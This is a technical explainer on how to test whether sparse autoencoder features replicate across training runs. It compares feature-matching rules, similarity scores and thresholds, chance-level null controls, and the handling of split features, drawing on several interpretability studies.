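Most of these comparisons keep the training data fixed. On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 12,288 features, changing the data made much more difference than changing the seed. The percentages are the share of features with a close enough nearest neighbour in the other dictionary:

| What differed | Features with a match |
|---|---|
| Seed | 55–56% |
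| Type of SAE | 43–60% |
| Number of active features (16 or 64) | 33–43% |
| Collection of text | 6–29% |

The 6% came from pairing TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, with RedPajama, a broad collection of mostly web text. The 29% came from pairing RedPajama with the Pile, which is also broad. Those two SAEs had the same seed, so different starting weights cannot explain the mismatch. These are single pairs of SAEs on one small network, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap is large. Smaller changes to the data may matter much less. Fel and colleagues saw a similar pattern of stability when they altered 5% or 10% of their dataset.

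A low overlap between datasets may reflect a real difference in what the SAEs learned, since an SAE trained on children's stories is unlikely to learn a feature for legal citations. But it also shows how strongly shared training data can bias the results, and agreement between seeds cannot rule out that bias. One possible remedy, which Gerasimov and colleagues attribute to Cho and colleagues, is to train the SAE on text the network generates. Cho and colleagues argue that outside text can be partly unlike anything the network has learned, and they report better agreement between seeds with generated text.

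### A checklist for setting up the runs

- Change whatever the claim says should not matter, and list everything that the runs still share.
- Score the dictionaries before the first training step. Independent runs should do no better than chance at that point.
- If the starting weights come from the data, as with k-means, compute them from a different sample for each run. Train an ordinary SAE from the same start as a control.
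- Shuffle the data differently in at least some pairs of runs.
- Record agreement throughout training, and continue after the reconstruction error levels off.
- Decide in advance which features count as alive, and report scores with and without the others. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, for example, requires a cosine above 0.1 between a feature's encoder and decoder directions.
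- Compare types of SAE at similar sparsity and reconstruction error, and search widely enough that the best setting is not at the edge of the range.
- Train enough runs. Song and colleagues find two or three sufficient for a stable average, but verdicts on single features need more. A feature that reappears in half of all runs will turn up in both of two other runs a quarter of the time.
- Find out which seeds produced any SAEs that you download.
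- For a claim about the network itself, include at least one run on a different dataset.

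## Matching features by the direction they point in

Most comparisons of two runs use decoder directions and follow the same four steps: scaling every direction to length 1, computing the cosine of every feature in one dictionary with every feature in the other, pairing the features, and summarising the pairs in a number. Both dictionaries must come from the same layer of the same network, since otherwise their directions lie in different spaces. The first two steps are routine, but the choices in the last two can change the result severalfold.

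### The cosine matrix

Let the columns of $A$ and $B$ be the decoder directions of the two runs after scaling. The cosine matrix is

$$C = A^{\top}B, \qquad C_{ij} = \langle a_i, b_j\rangle.$$

Row $i$ lists the cosines of feature $i$ in run A with every feature in run B. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features have about a billion such cosines. The encoder directions give a second matrix of the same size, and matching features with it can produce different pairs.

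### Four ways to pair features

Suppose each run has two features, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in A with the most similar feature in B. Here A1 and A2 are both paired with B1. The mean maximum cosine is the average of these highest cosines, here 0.875. B2 is unmatched, so the score would be the same if B2 pointed in a direction unrelated to both A1 and A2. Starting from run B gives a different score, 0.85, because B1 and B2 are both paired with A1. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* deals with this by averaging the A-to-B and B-to-A scores.

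Mutual nearest-neighbour matching keeps a pair only if each feature is the other's best match. A1 and B1 qualify, and A2 and B2 stay unmatched.

Greedy matching pairs the two features with the highest cosine in the matrix, removes them, and repeats. It pairs A1 with B1 first, which leaves A2 to pair with B2 at a cosine of 0.10.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2, its second-closest match, and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65. The greedy pairs total 1.00.

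| Rule | Pairs | Average cosine | Features in A matched above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | A1–B1, A2–B1 | 0.875 | 100% |
| Mutual nearest neighbour | A1–B1 | 0.90 | 50% |
| Greedy one-to-one | A1–B1, A2–B2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Hungarian one-to-one | A1–B2, A2–B1 | 0.825 | 100% |

Nearest-neighbour matching can hide a poor dictionary. If run A learned 1,000 near-copies of one direction and run B contained that direction once, the mean maximum cosine from A to B would be close to 1, even though A had found only one feature. Computing the mean from B to A would expose the problem, because B's other features would have no close match in A.

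The Hungarian algorithm avoids this, but it maximises total similarity, which doesn't always produce the pairs a researcher wants. Someone who wants to carry A1's label over to run B should look at B1 first. When the dictionaries have equal width, the algorithm also gives every feature a partner, so a feature with no real counterpart is paired with whichever one is left over.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, define the other three rules and prefer mutual nearest neighbours as the most conservative. It is the most conservative of those three. Greedy matching always keeps a pair whose cosine is the highest in both its row and its column, so the mutual rule never finds more matches than the greedy one at a given threshold. The Hungarian algorithm does not fit into this order. With a threshold of 0.88 in the example, it finds no matches, while the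 mutual rule finds one.

In practice, the choice between nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching may matter less than the example suggests. Paulo and Belrose found that most features had the same cosine under both. The exceptions were features whose nearest neighbour was matched to another feature, and the fraction of features counted as shared hardly changed. This result comes from one family of SAEs, though, and a dictionary with many near-duplicate features could behave differently.

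### PW-MCC and its computing cost

Song and colleagues combine Hungarian matching with an average to get the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of $n$ features each,

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\langle a_i,\, a'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_{\pi(i)}\|},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. With more than two runs, they average the score over all pairs of runs. The two-feature example has a PW-MCC of 0.825. A score of exactly 1 would mean strong feature consistency, that is, the same directions up to order, scale and sign.

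The Hungarian algorithm's running time grows as $n^3$, so doubling the width can make it eight times slower. Song and colleagues needed a few hours for dictionaries of 65,536 features. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose did their study, reported needing eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory for 131,072 features. Nearest-neighbour matching needs only one pass through the matrix, and a program can process it in blocks without storing it all. This makes it a practical choice for very wide dictionaries, preferably in both directions.

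### What a cosine of 0.7 means

An average such as PW-MCC doesn't distinguish a dictionary of mediocre matches from one that mixes excellent matches with failures. Many papers therefore report the share of features whose match exceeds a threshold, usually 0.7.

A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. If two directions of length 1 have this cosine, 49% of the first one's squared length lies along the second, and the other 51% is at right angles to it. This is still far closer than unrelated directions normally are in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so a cosine of 0.7 is good evidence that two features are related, though poor evidence that they are the same.

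Matches at this level are also not transitive. If A1 has a cosine of 0.7 with B1, and B1 has a cosine of 0.7 with C1 in a third run, A1 and C1 can be up to 91 degrees apart. A researcher who passes a label from run to run could end up applying it to an unrelated feature.

The 0.7 threshold came from one experiment on a pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M. EleutherAI explained in an early blog post that this threshold excluded over 99% of features whose encoder and decoder matchings gave different partners. It was a sensible choice for those SAEs, but later papers have used it for other networks and other types of SAE, where the cosines may be distributed quite differently.

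The third common summary is the share of features that have the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings. Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared feature requires this agreement and also requires both cosines to meet a threshold of 0.7.

These summaries can disagree even about which of two methods is better. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tests an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, on SAEs with 1,568 features trained on images of handwritten digits. The figures compare runs with different seeds:

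| Weight penalty | Mean maximum cosine | Nearest neighbour above 0.7 | Shared by the strict definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 48% | 1.7% |
| L2 | 0.39 | 43% | 12.5% |

The penalty made the runs less alike by the first two measures but about seven times more alike by the strict one. Without the penalty, many decoder directions had a close neighbour in the other run, but the encoders probably disagreed, which only the strict measure would detect.

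The percentage of shared features also depends on the denominator. In the same paper's experiments on Pythia-70M, a small language model, the L2 penalty raised the strictly shared portion of live features from under 2% to about 35%, but it also killed most of the dictionary. With 40 active features per input, one SAE kept 1,699 live features out of 16,384. Thirty-five per cent of 1,699 is about 600 features, while 2% of the full dictionary is about 330. The number of shared features therefore rose by a much smaller factor than the percentage, which rose at least tenfold.

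### Nine runs on the same data

The best-known evidence that SAEs depend on the seed comes from Paulo and Belrose. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth block of neurons in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens for each SAE and varied only the starting weights.

By the strict definition, two of these runs shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30%. Both figures appeared in a January 2025 preprint and are unchanged in the version published at ICLR in 2026. EleutherAI's earlier blog post reported 53% for what seems to be the same Pythia set-up and definition, and neither text explains the difference. A ten-point gap between two studies of this kind may therefore not reflect a real difference in agreement.

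The matched cosines had two peaks, one for features with close counterparts and one for features whose partners were relatively unrelated. The average cosine was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on the partner and 0.33 where they disagreed. Two peaks make a threshold easier to defend, because moving it within the gap between them reclassifies few features.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and compared all nine. About 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So the 42% is an average over features that differ widely, from some that reappear in nearly every run to others that hardly ever do.

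The share of features unique to one run fell slowly as the number of runs grew. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some features would remain unmatched however many runs were added, although nine runs are few for such an extrapolation.

Three training choices changed the overlap on Pythia-160M:

- Wider dictionaries overlapped less.
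- Allowing more active features per input also reduced the overlap.
- Longer training increased it.

The fixed amount of data may explain part of the width effect. If the width doubles and the number of active features per input stays the same, each feature is active half as often and has fewer examples to learn from. But this can't be the whole explanation, because overlap also falls when more features are active per input, which gives each feature more examples. The strict threshold isn't the whole explanation either. EleutherAI reported that at a width of about 131,000, over 30% of features failed even a weaker test, which requires only that the encoder and decoder match a feature to the same partner, whatever the cosine.

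Many unmatched features were still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature from text that activated it, then tested whether the model could use the description to tell activating passages from others. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would score 0.5. Features found in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. One feature, which scored 0.87, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to single characters or short strings inside longer words.

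They picked that example for its contrast, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. The second run could also have covered Supreme Court citations with several features together instead of one. But the example does show that researchers can't dismiss every unmatched feature as meaningless.

### A PW-MCC of 0.8

Song and colleagues sound much more optimistic. Their TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and nearly as high on Gemma 2 2B, so they conclude that high consistency is attainable with the right type of SAE and the right settings.

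TopK ranked first among the seven types of SAE tested on both networks, but the order of the other six differed between the networks. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, scored 0.49 on Pythia-160M and 0.74 on Gemma 2 2B.

A single average also hides large differences between features. For the TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched features that were active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51. The average rose with activity and reached 0.96 for the most active group, although that group had only 33 features. Paulo and Belrose found that their rarest features tended to have no counterpart, but many unmatched features were more active than the features found in every run.

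The full results of Song and colleagues' test with feature descriptions show how closely cosine follows meaning. GPT-4.1 wrote each description from the ten text segments that activated the feature most strongly, and it also gave the ratings, from 1 to 10:

| Cosine of the pair | Number of pairs | Average similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.11–0.20 | 311 | 2.2 |
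| 0.20–0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

The bottom row scores far higher than the others, so cosine carries information about what features respond to. It is less reliable for individual pairs. One pair in the 0.34–0.58 range had two features for the word "yellow", and their descriptions scored 9 out of 10, yet a cosine threshold of 0.7 would count the pair as a failure to replicate. Another pair in the same range, with one feature for diseases such as cancer and one for important topics in scientific research, scored 5.

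The ratings come from only 20 pairs per row, and descriptions based on the ten strongest examples can miss differences in weaker activations. The ratings support cosine as a rough guide to meaning but give little basis for choosing a cut-off.

### Why the two papers sound opposed

The headline figures, 42% and 0.82, are not on the same scale, and the experiments behind them differ in other ways too:

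| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where in Pythia-160M | Output of the neurons in layer 6 | Residual stream, layer 8 |
| Width | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training data | 8 billion tokens | 500 million tokens |
| Measure | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | Average absolute decoder cosine |
| Result | 42% | 0.82 |

An average cosine of 0.82 doesn't determine what share of pairs are above 0.7. For example, 40% of pairs could have a cosine of 1 and the other 60% a cosine of 0.7. Song and colleagues' counts in the table of descriptions narrow the share to between about 54% and 83%. The strict definition also requires the encoders to agree, which would lower the share further.

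We can also convert Paulo and Belrose's result into an average cosine for the whole dictionary. They report averages of 0.72 for features whose two matchings agree and 0.33 for the rest. At least 42% of features must be in the first group, so the overall average lies between 0.49 and 0.72. That is still below 0.82, so the choice of measure explains only part of the gap.

Differences in set-up probably explain much of the remainder. Song and colleagues used a narrower dictionary, and Paulo and Belrose found that narrower dictionaries overlap more. Song and colleagues also selected the sparsity setting with the highest PW-MCC, though their shorter training should have lowered agreement. The two teams studied different parts of the network, and nobody has rerun either study with the other's settings and measure.

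Both conclusions can be right, because much of the disagreement is about what would count as success. Paulo and Belrose tested whether an SAE finds one complete list of the network's features. They found that 35% of features had no counterpart in eight other runs, which is strong evidence that the SAEs they trained do not. Song and colleagues argued that consistency is worth measuring and that design choices can improve it, though they accept that making every feature reappear is difficult.

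### Reporting in 2026

Recent papers still mostly use these measures, but some now publish several at once. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For Qwen3-8B, an open language model, the SAEs trained on 50 million tokens compared with the reference as follows. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features over a batch of inputs:

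| Type of SAE | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Both cosines also above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 82% | 62% | 41% | 30% |
| BatchTopK | 85% | 73% | 49% | 18% |

An author could accurately summarise the single comparison in the BatchTopK row as 85% or 18% agreement, depending on the threshold. The threshold also determines which type of SAE looks more reproducible, with BatchTopK ahead at 0.5 and ReLU ahead at 0.7. On Pythia-160M, however, ReLU was ahead at all three thresholds. Differences in threshold alone could explain some of the published disagreement about whether TopK-style SAEs are more stable than ReLU ones.

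Getting the same partner from encoder and decoder matching is a weak form of agreement. In one Gemma 2 2B example from Ghosh and colleagues, both matchings paired a feature for medical words, particularly about cancer, with one for mathematical expressions and code. The pair's encoder and decoder cosines averaged between 0.4 and 0.6.

The SAEs also seem to have shared starting weights. Two of the three matched pairs printed as examples have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507), which would rarely happen with independent starting weights. The pair at 2782 had an average cosine below 0.2 and clearly different descriptions, so a trace of the shared starting weights may be all that linked the two features. If so, the 85% partly measures how far training had moved the directions, and a comparison with different seeds would give a lower figure.

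The same problem may affect the results of Borobia and colleagues, who studied pruning, which shrinks a network by setting many of its weights to zero. When they changed only the SAE's seed, between 1.1% and 3.9% of features matched under the mutual nearest-neighbour rule at a threshold of 0.7. Their SAEs saw only 1.5 million distinct tokens, so too little data seems a likelier cause than the one they propose, which is that a wide dictionary allows many equally good decompositions. Ghosh and colleagues found strictly shared portions of just 1% to 2% for BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens.

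When Borobia and colleagues compared SAEs trained on the original network with SAEs trained on lightly pruned versions of it, 50% to 80% of features matched. They take the contrast with the lower match rate across seeds as confirmation that they were measuring real effects of pruning. But it would be strange if changing the network disturbed the features so much less than changing the seed. They used seed 0 as the reference here, and if the SAEs on the pruned networks also had seed 0, each pair began training with identical directions.

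A shared starting point in training might also explain the paper's most surprising result, that rarely active features survive pruning best. In Gemma 3 1B, after the 30% of weights with the smallest magnitude were removed, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most active fifth. Rarely active features get fewer updates during training, so they would stay closer to a shared starting point however pruning changed the network.

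## Finding the score that chance alone would give

Matching always picks out similar pairs, so even two unrelated dictionaries score above zero. The chance level is the score that the same procedure gives two decompositions with no real correspondence. Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of 0.47 for L1 SAEs on Pythia-160M. That score is good evidence of partial agreement if the chance level is 0.15, but almost no evidence if it is 0.46. Both levels are possible in that model's 768-dimensional residual stream, depending on how the researcher built the dictionaries.

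### The closest of many random directions

Take one direction of length 1 in $d$ dimensions and draw a second at random, with every direction equally likely. Their cosine averages zero and its square averages $1/d$, because the squared length of 1 divides evenly, on average, among $d$ perpendicular axes. In 768 dimensions a typical cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.04. Much larger values are rare. A standard bound, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also uses, is

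$$P(\cos \ge t) \le e^{-dt^2/2}.$$

But matching compares a feature with all $m$ features of the other dictionary and keeps a close one. Of $m$ random directions, at most $m\,e^{-dt^2/2}$ on average have a cosine of $t$ or more. This number drops to 1 at

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}},$$

which is roughly where the largest of the $m$ cosines lies. For $d = 768$ and $m = 16{,}384$, $\ln m$ is 9.7 and the formula gives $\sqrt{19.4/768}$, or about 0.16.

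The last column of this table gives the median of the largest absolute cosine, calculated directly from the distribution of random angles:

| Space | Random candidates | Formula | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 768 dimensions | 16,384 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2,304 dimensions | 73,728 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 dimensions | 131,072 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| A small artificial space, 8 dimensions | 16 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

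For the three language models, the formula gives values that are slightly too high but good enough for planning an experiment. It also fits Song and colleagues' description ratings, which averaged only about 2 out of 10 when the cosine was below 0.2.

The score expected by chance rises slowly as dictionaries get wider. Chance therefore cannot explain why wider dictionaries agreed less in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, and correcting for it would make the decline slightly steeper.

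Searching for the best match among random directions affects average similarity much more than it affects the number of matches above a high threshold. Two dictionaries of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions form 268 million pairs, and the closest pair has a cosine of only about 0.22. Random search therefore doesn't explain a match above 0.7 in a space this large, although a shared starting point or a shared offset could.

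### Why the formula fails in small spaces

Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that the angle $\theta$ between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a density exactly proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{d-2}$. They prove that all the angles among $n$ random directions stay close to 90 degrees when $\ln n$ is small compared with $d$. The ratio $(\ln n)/d$ is 0.013 for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. It is 0.35 for 16 directions in 8 dimensions, so the angles can't all be assumed to be close to 90 degrees.

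The density also gives the chance level for Song and colleagues' test with 16 planted features in 8 dimensions. A random direction has an absolute cosine above 0.68 with a given direction about 4.4% of the time. The probability that all 16 candidates fall below 0.68 is $0.956^{16}$, or about one half, so 0.68 is the median absolute cosine for the nearest candidate.

The one-to-one matching in that test lowers the chance level somewhat. Treating the 256 cosines as independent gives a rough estimate of a little over 0.6. These figures are calculated from the geometry, and Song and colleagues do not report them. The TopK SAEs' 0.97 is far above chance, but the standard SAEs' 0.63 may be no better than a random dictionary would achieve, especially as the score peaked at 0.72 during training and then fell. Scoring a few hundred random dictionaries in the same way would take seconds and show whether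 this is true.

### Correcting a score for chance

Once we know the chance level $s_0$, we can rescale a score $s$ so that chance becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

Suppose 40% of features have a match at 0.95 and the rest score at a chance level of 0.15. The average is $0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.47$, and the corrected score is $(0.47 - 0.15)/0.85$, or about 0.38. This is close to 0.4, the fraction of features with a match, because features at chance level now contribute nothing. But the corrected score is still an average, so it would be the same if every feature had a match at 0.47.

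The correction lowers low scores more than high ones. With a chance level of 0.15, the TopK SAEs' PW-MCC of 0.82 on Pythia-160M becomes 0.79, while the L1 SAEs' 0.47 becomes 0.38. In the 8-dimensional test, a chance level of 0.6 would lower a score of 0.97 to about 0.93 and a score of 0.63 to about 0.08.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses the same form with a stricter zero point. It compares whole layers of different networks and computes null scores by shuffling how inputs are paired between the two networks. It then subtracts a high quantile of the null scores, usually the 95th percentile, instead of their average, and sets negative results to zero. This matters more for a single feature than for an average over thousands of features, where it makes little difference because the average hardly varies from one random dictionary to the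 next. In the Pythia-160M setting, the 95th percentile for the nearest of 16,384 random directions is about 0.17, compared with a median of 0.15.

The chance score has to come from the same full analysis as the reported score. If a researcher compares every layer of one network with every layer of another and reports the best pair, selecting that pair inflates the score. Gröger and colleagues show that correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum leaves some of the inflation. The researcher also has to take the maximum over all pairs in each shuffle. For dictionaries, this means rerunning the matching on each random dictionary, along with any search over layers or settings that produced the reported score.

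The chance level also depends on the task. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used SAE codes to find the same theorem in two proof languages, and repeated the test with a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity. Their score is 1 when the right theorem always ranks first:

| Languages | SAE | Random dictionary | Corrected score |
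|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Isabelle | 0.961 | 0.865 | 0.71 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.661 | 0.146 | 0.60 |

The corrected scores, which are not in the paper, are much closer together than the raw ones. Lean 4 and Isabelle statements look alike as text, so even random directions are enough to match most of the pairs.

### When all the directions share an offset

So far the random directions have been spread evenly over the space, but activation vectors often aren't, because their average can be far from zero. If every direction in both dictionaries includes this average as a component, all the cosines rise.

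Suppose each direction is $\mu + u_i$, where $\mu$ is the shared offset and the individual parts $u_i$ have equal length and are at right angles to $\mu$ and to each other. Then any two directions have the cosine

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \|u\|^2},$$

which is the share of the squared length that comes from the offset. Brzozowski and Chung measured the effect on k-means centroids, which serve as the starting directions of archetypal SAEs. On layer 6 of Pythia-160M, two centroids had an average cosine of 0.362. After Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation vector, the average was 0.002. On DINOv2 it fell from 0.298 to $-0.001$.

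The offset raises the chance score in addition to the effect of searching. If 36% of the squared length is shared and the rest of each direction is random, the nearest of 16,384 directions has a cosine of about $0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.15$, or 0.46. This is the second chance level in the opening example.

Fel and colleagues wrote that they standardised each coordinate of the activation vectors, which would have removed the offset. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library. If the published experiments used the same code, the offset inflated the stability scores for archetypal SAEs, in addition to the inflation from the shared starting point.

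Ordinary SAEs are probably less affected, because their decoder offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ can absorb the mean. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) compared the cosines within learned dictionaries with those of random vectors and found the learned ones only slightly higher, with somewhat more large values. A quick test for two dictionaries is to average all the entries of their cosine matrix, without taking absolute values. This average equals the inner product of the two average directions, so it takes almost no compute, and it should be near zero. If it isn't, the activation vectors can be centred before clustering or training, as Brzozowski and Chung recommend.

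### Random directions with the real covariance

Even after centring, activation vectors usually vary far more along some directions than others. Two dictionaries may agree partly because most features in both point in high-variance directions. Random directions drawn from a normal distribution with the activations' covariance, then scaled to length 1, give a null that includes this effect.

If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, the cosine between two such directions has a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$, where

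$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

is the effective number of dimensions. (The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries.) A layer with 768 dimensions but an effective number of 100 would have a chance level of roughly 0.4 for 16,384 candidates, well above the 0.15 for evenly spread directions.

Random directions also carry information about the data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* fixed the decoder directions of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B at random values and trained only the encoder and offsets. These SAEs explained 43% of the variance when the directions were evenly spread and 57% when they were drawn using the data's covariance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE.

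### SAEs with frozen random decoders

For decoder cosines, a frozen random decoder adds nothing to a plain set of random directions, since its directions never change. It is useful for measures that involve the encoder, such as agreement in codes, descriptions or effects. The same experiments included a softer version, in which each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features:

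| Decoder | Variance explained | Concept accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Close to a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen, real covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen, evenly spread | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Concept accuracy measures how well the single best feature predicts something about the text, such as its sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts. Descriptions of features were almost as accurate for SAEs that stayed close to a random start (0.88) as for fully trained ones (0.90).

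*Sanity Checks* overstates its results when it concludes that the baselines match trained SAEs. With three seeds each, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of variance explained and in 41 of 60 comparisons of the other two measures. But the margins are often so small that an accurate description or a successful edit is weak evidence that an SAE learned the right directions.

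The softer version also helps estimate how much similarity a shared seed can produce. If two SAEs start from the same directions, then move in unrelated ways until each feature has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, their matched features will have a cosine of about $0.8^2$, or 0.64. The nulls based on evenly spread directions and on the real covariance don't account for this similarity, because both assume independent starts.

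A control can also fail to train properly. This evidently happened to one frozen-decoder SAE on Llama 3 8B, which explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on concept accuracy. Beating such a control proves little, so researchers should report how well their controls reconstruct the data.

### SAEs trained on Gaussian surrogate data

An SAE may find consistent directions in any data with the right covariance, even if the data contain no sparse features. Li (2026) tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* by training SAEs on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the activations of a layer in an image network. These vectors vary as much as the activations in each direction but have none of their sparse structure.

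The surrogate SAEs imitated the real ones more closely than SAEs with random decoders did. At layer 11 of SigLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, the surrogates left 10.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 9.6% for SAEs trained on the real activations. SAEs with random decoders left 14.0% unexplained and had 929 features active on each image patch, compared with 223.

Matching a real SAE with a surrogate SAE shows how many of the real SAE's features the covariance alone could produce. Matching two surrogate SAEs with different seeds shows how much agreement the training procedure produces when there are no features to find. The second comparison is the better baseline for a PW-MCC between two real runs, because both SAEs have gone through training.

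### Shuffled matches

Shuffling keeps both trained dictionaries but randomly reassigns which features are paired. Dictionary width, sparsity and the typical strength of the codes stay the same, so any difference between the original and shuffled scores must come from the pairing. Li used this control in a test of the effects of removing features, and none of the shuffled pairs passed.

For cosines, simple shuffling underestimates the chance level, because a random pair reflects a shared offset but not the search for the best partner among thousands. In the example with the offset, shuffled pairs would average 0.36, although the true chance level is 0.46. For measures based on codes, one can shuffle the inputs and repeat the matching, so that the chance score includes the effect of the search.

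A similar control for directions is to write the second dictionary in terms of the activations' principal components, flip the sign of each component at random, using the same flips for every direction, and match again. This preserves all angles within that dictionary and the amount it places on each component, but most directions no longer line up with their counterparts in the first dictionary. The control only makes sense for centred activations.

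### SAEs trained on a random network

None of these controls can show whether the network learned the features. Some features might exist before the network is trained, because the text has structure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored the features with a description test much like Paulo and Belrose's.

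In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. Scores were near chance only in a further control, which replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. This suggests that random networks score well because they still turn the same token into a similar vector each time. An SAE can then find a feature for that token, and such a feature is easy to describe.

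The scores did not reflect one difference between the random and trained networks. Features from random networks tended to be active on one or a few distinct tokens, while features in later layers of the trained networks were active on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things.

Earlier work by Bricken and colleagues found a clearer gap, with interpretability scores that distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. An early version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but the later title, which is about the metrics, describes the evidence better.

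These experiments measured interpretability and reconstruction, not agreement between seeds. To use a random network as a null for agreement, a researcher would train two SAEs on it with different seeds and match their features. Both SAEs need to use the same random network, because the directions in two different ones lie in different coordinates. It would also help to score single-token features separately, because they seem the most likely to reappear even when the network has learned nothing.

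### Choosing a null for the claim

| Claim | Null control to beat |
|---|---|
| Two dictionaries are closer than unrelated directions would be | Evenly spread random directions, with the full matching procedure |
| The agreement is more than a shared preference for high-variance directions | Random directions with the real covariance |
| The agreement comes from sparse structure in the activations | Pairs of SAEs trained on Gaussian surrogate data |
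| Accurate descriptions or successful edits depend on learned directions | SAEs with frozen random decoders |
| A feature's assigned partner is better than another trained feature | Shuffled matches |
| The network acquired the features in training | Pairs of SAEs trained on one random network |
| Two SAEs with the same starting weights agree because of the data | SAEs with those starting weights, one of them trained on surrogate data |

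## Handling features that are split or mixed differently

A null control guards only against false replication. One-to-one matching can still give a falsely low score when several features in one run together represent what a single feature represents in the other, or when the two runs' features span the same subspace along different axes.

### How splitting lowers the score

Suppose a broad feature points along the average of $n$ narrower ones, and any two of the narrow directions have a cosine of $c$. The cosine between the broad direction and each narrow one is then

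$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)c}{n}}.$$

For perpendicular directions, $c = 0$ and the formula reduces to $1/\sqrt{n}$. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) derives the same factor for one-to-one scores when each unit of one system mixes $n$ features equally. The factor is 0.58 for three narrow features, as in the French example, and 0.38 for seven. But if the seven directions have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the result is 0.76, which passes the usual threshold of 0.7. Whether a split looks like a failure therefore depends heavily on how similar the narrow directions are.

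In the discussion under *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask describe a weekday feature in a GPT-2 dictionary of 768 features. In a dictionary of 49,152, it split into separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on, and its direction was close to the average of their directions. One-to-one matching can pair the weekday feature with only one of the day features.

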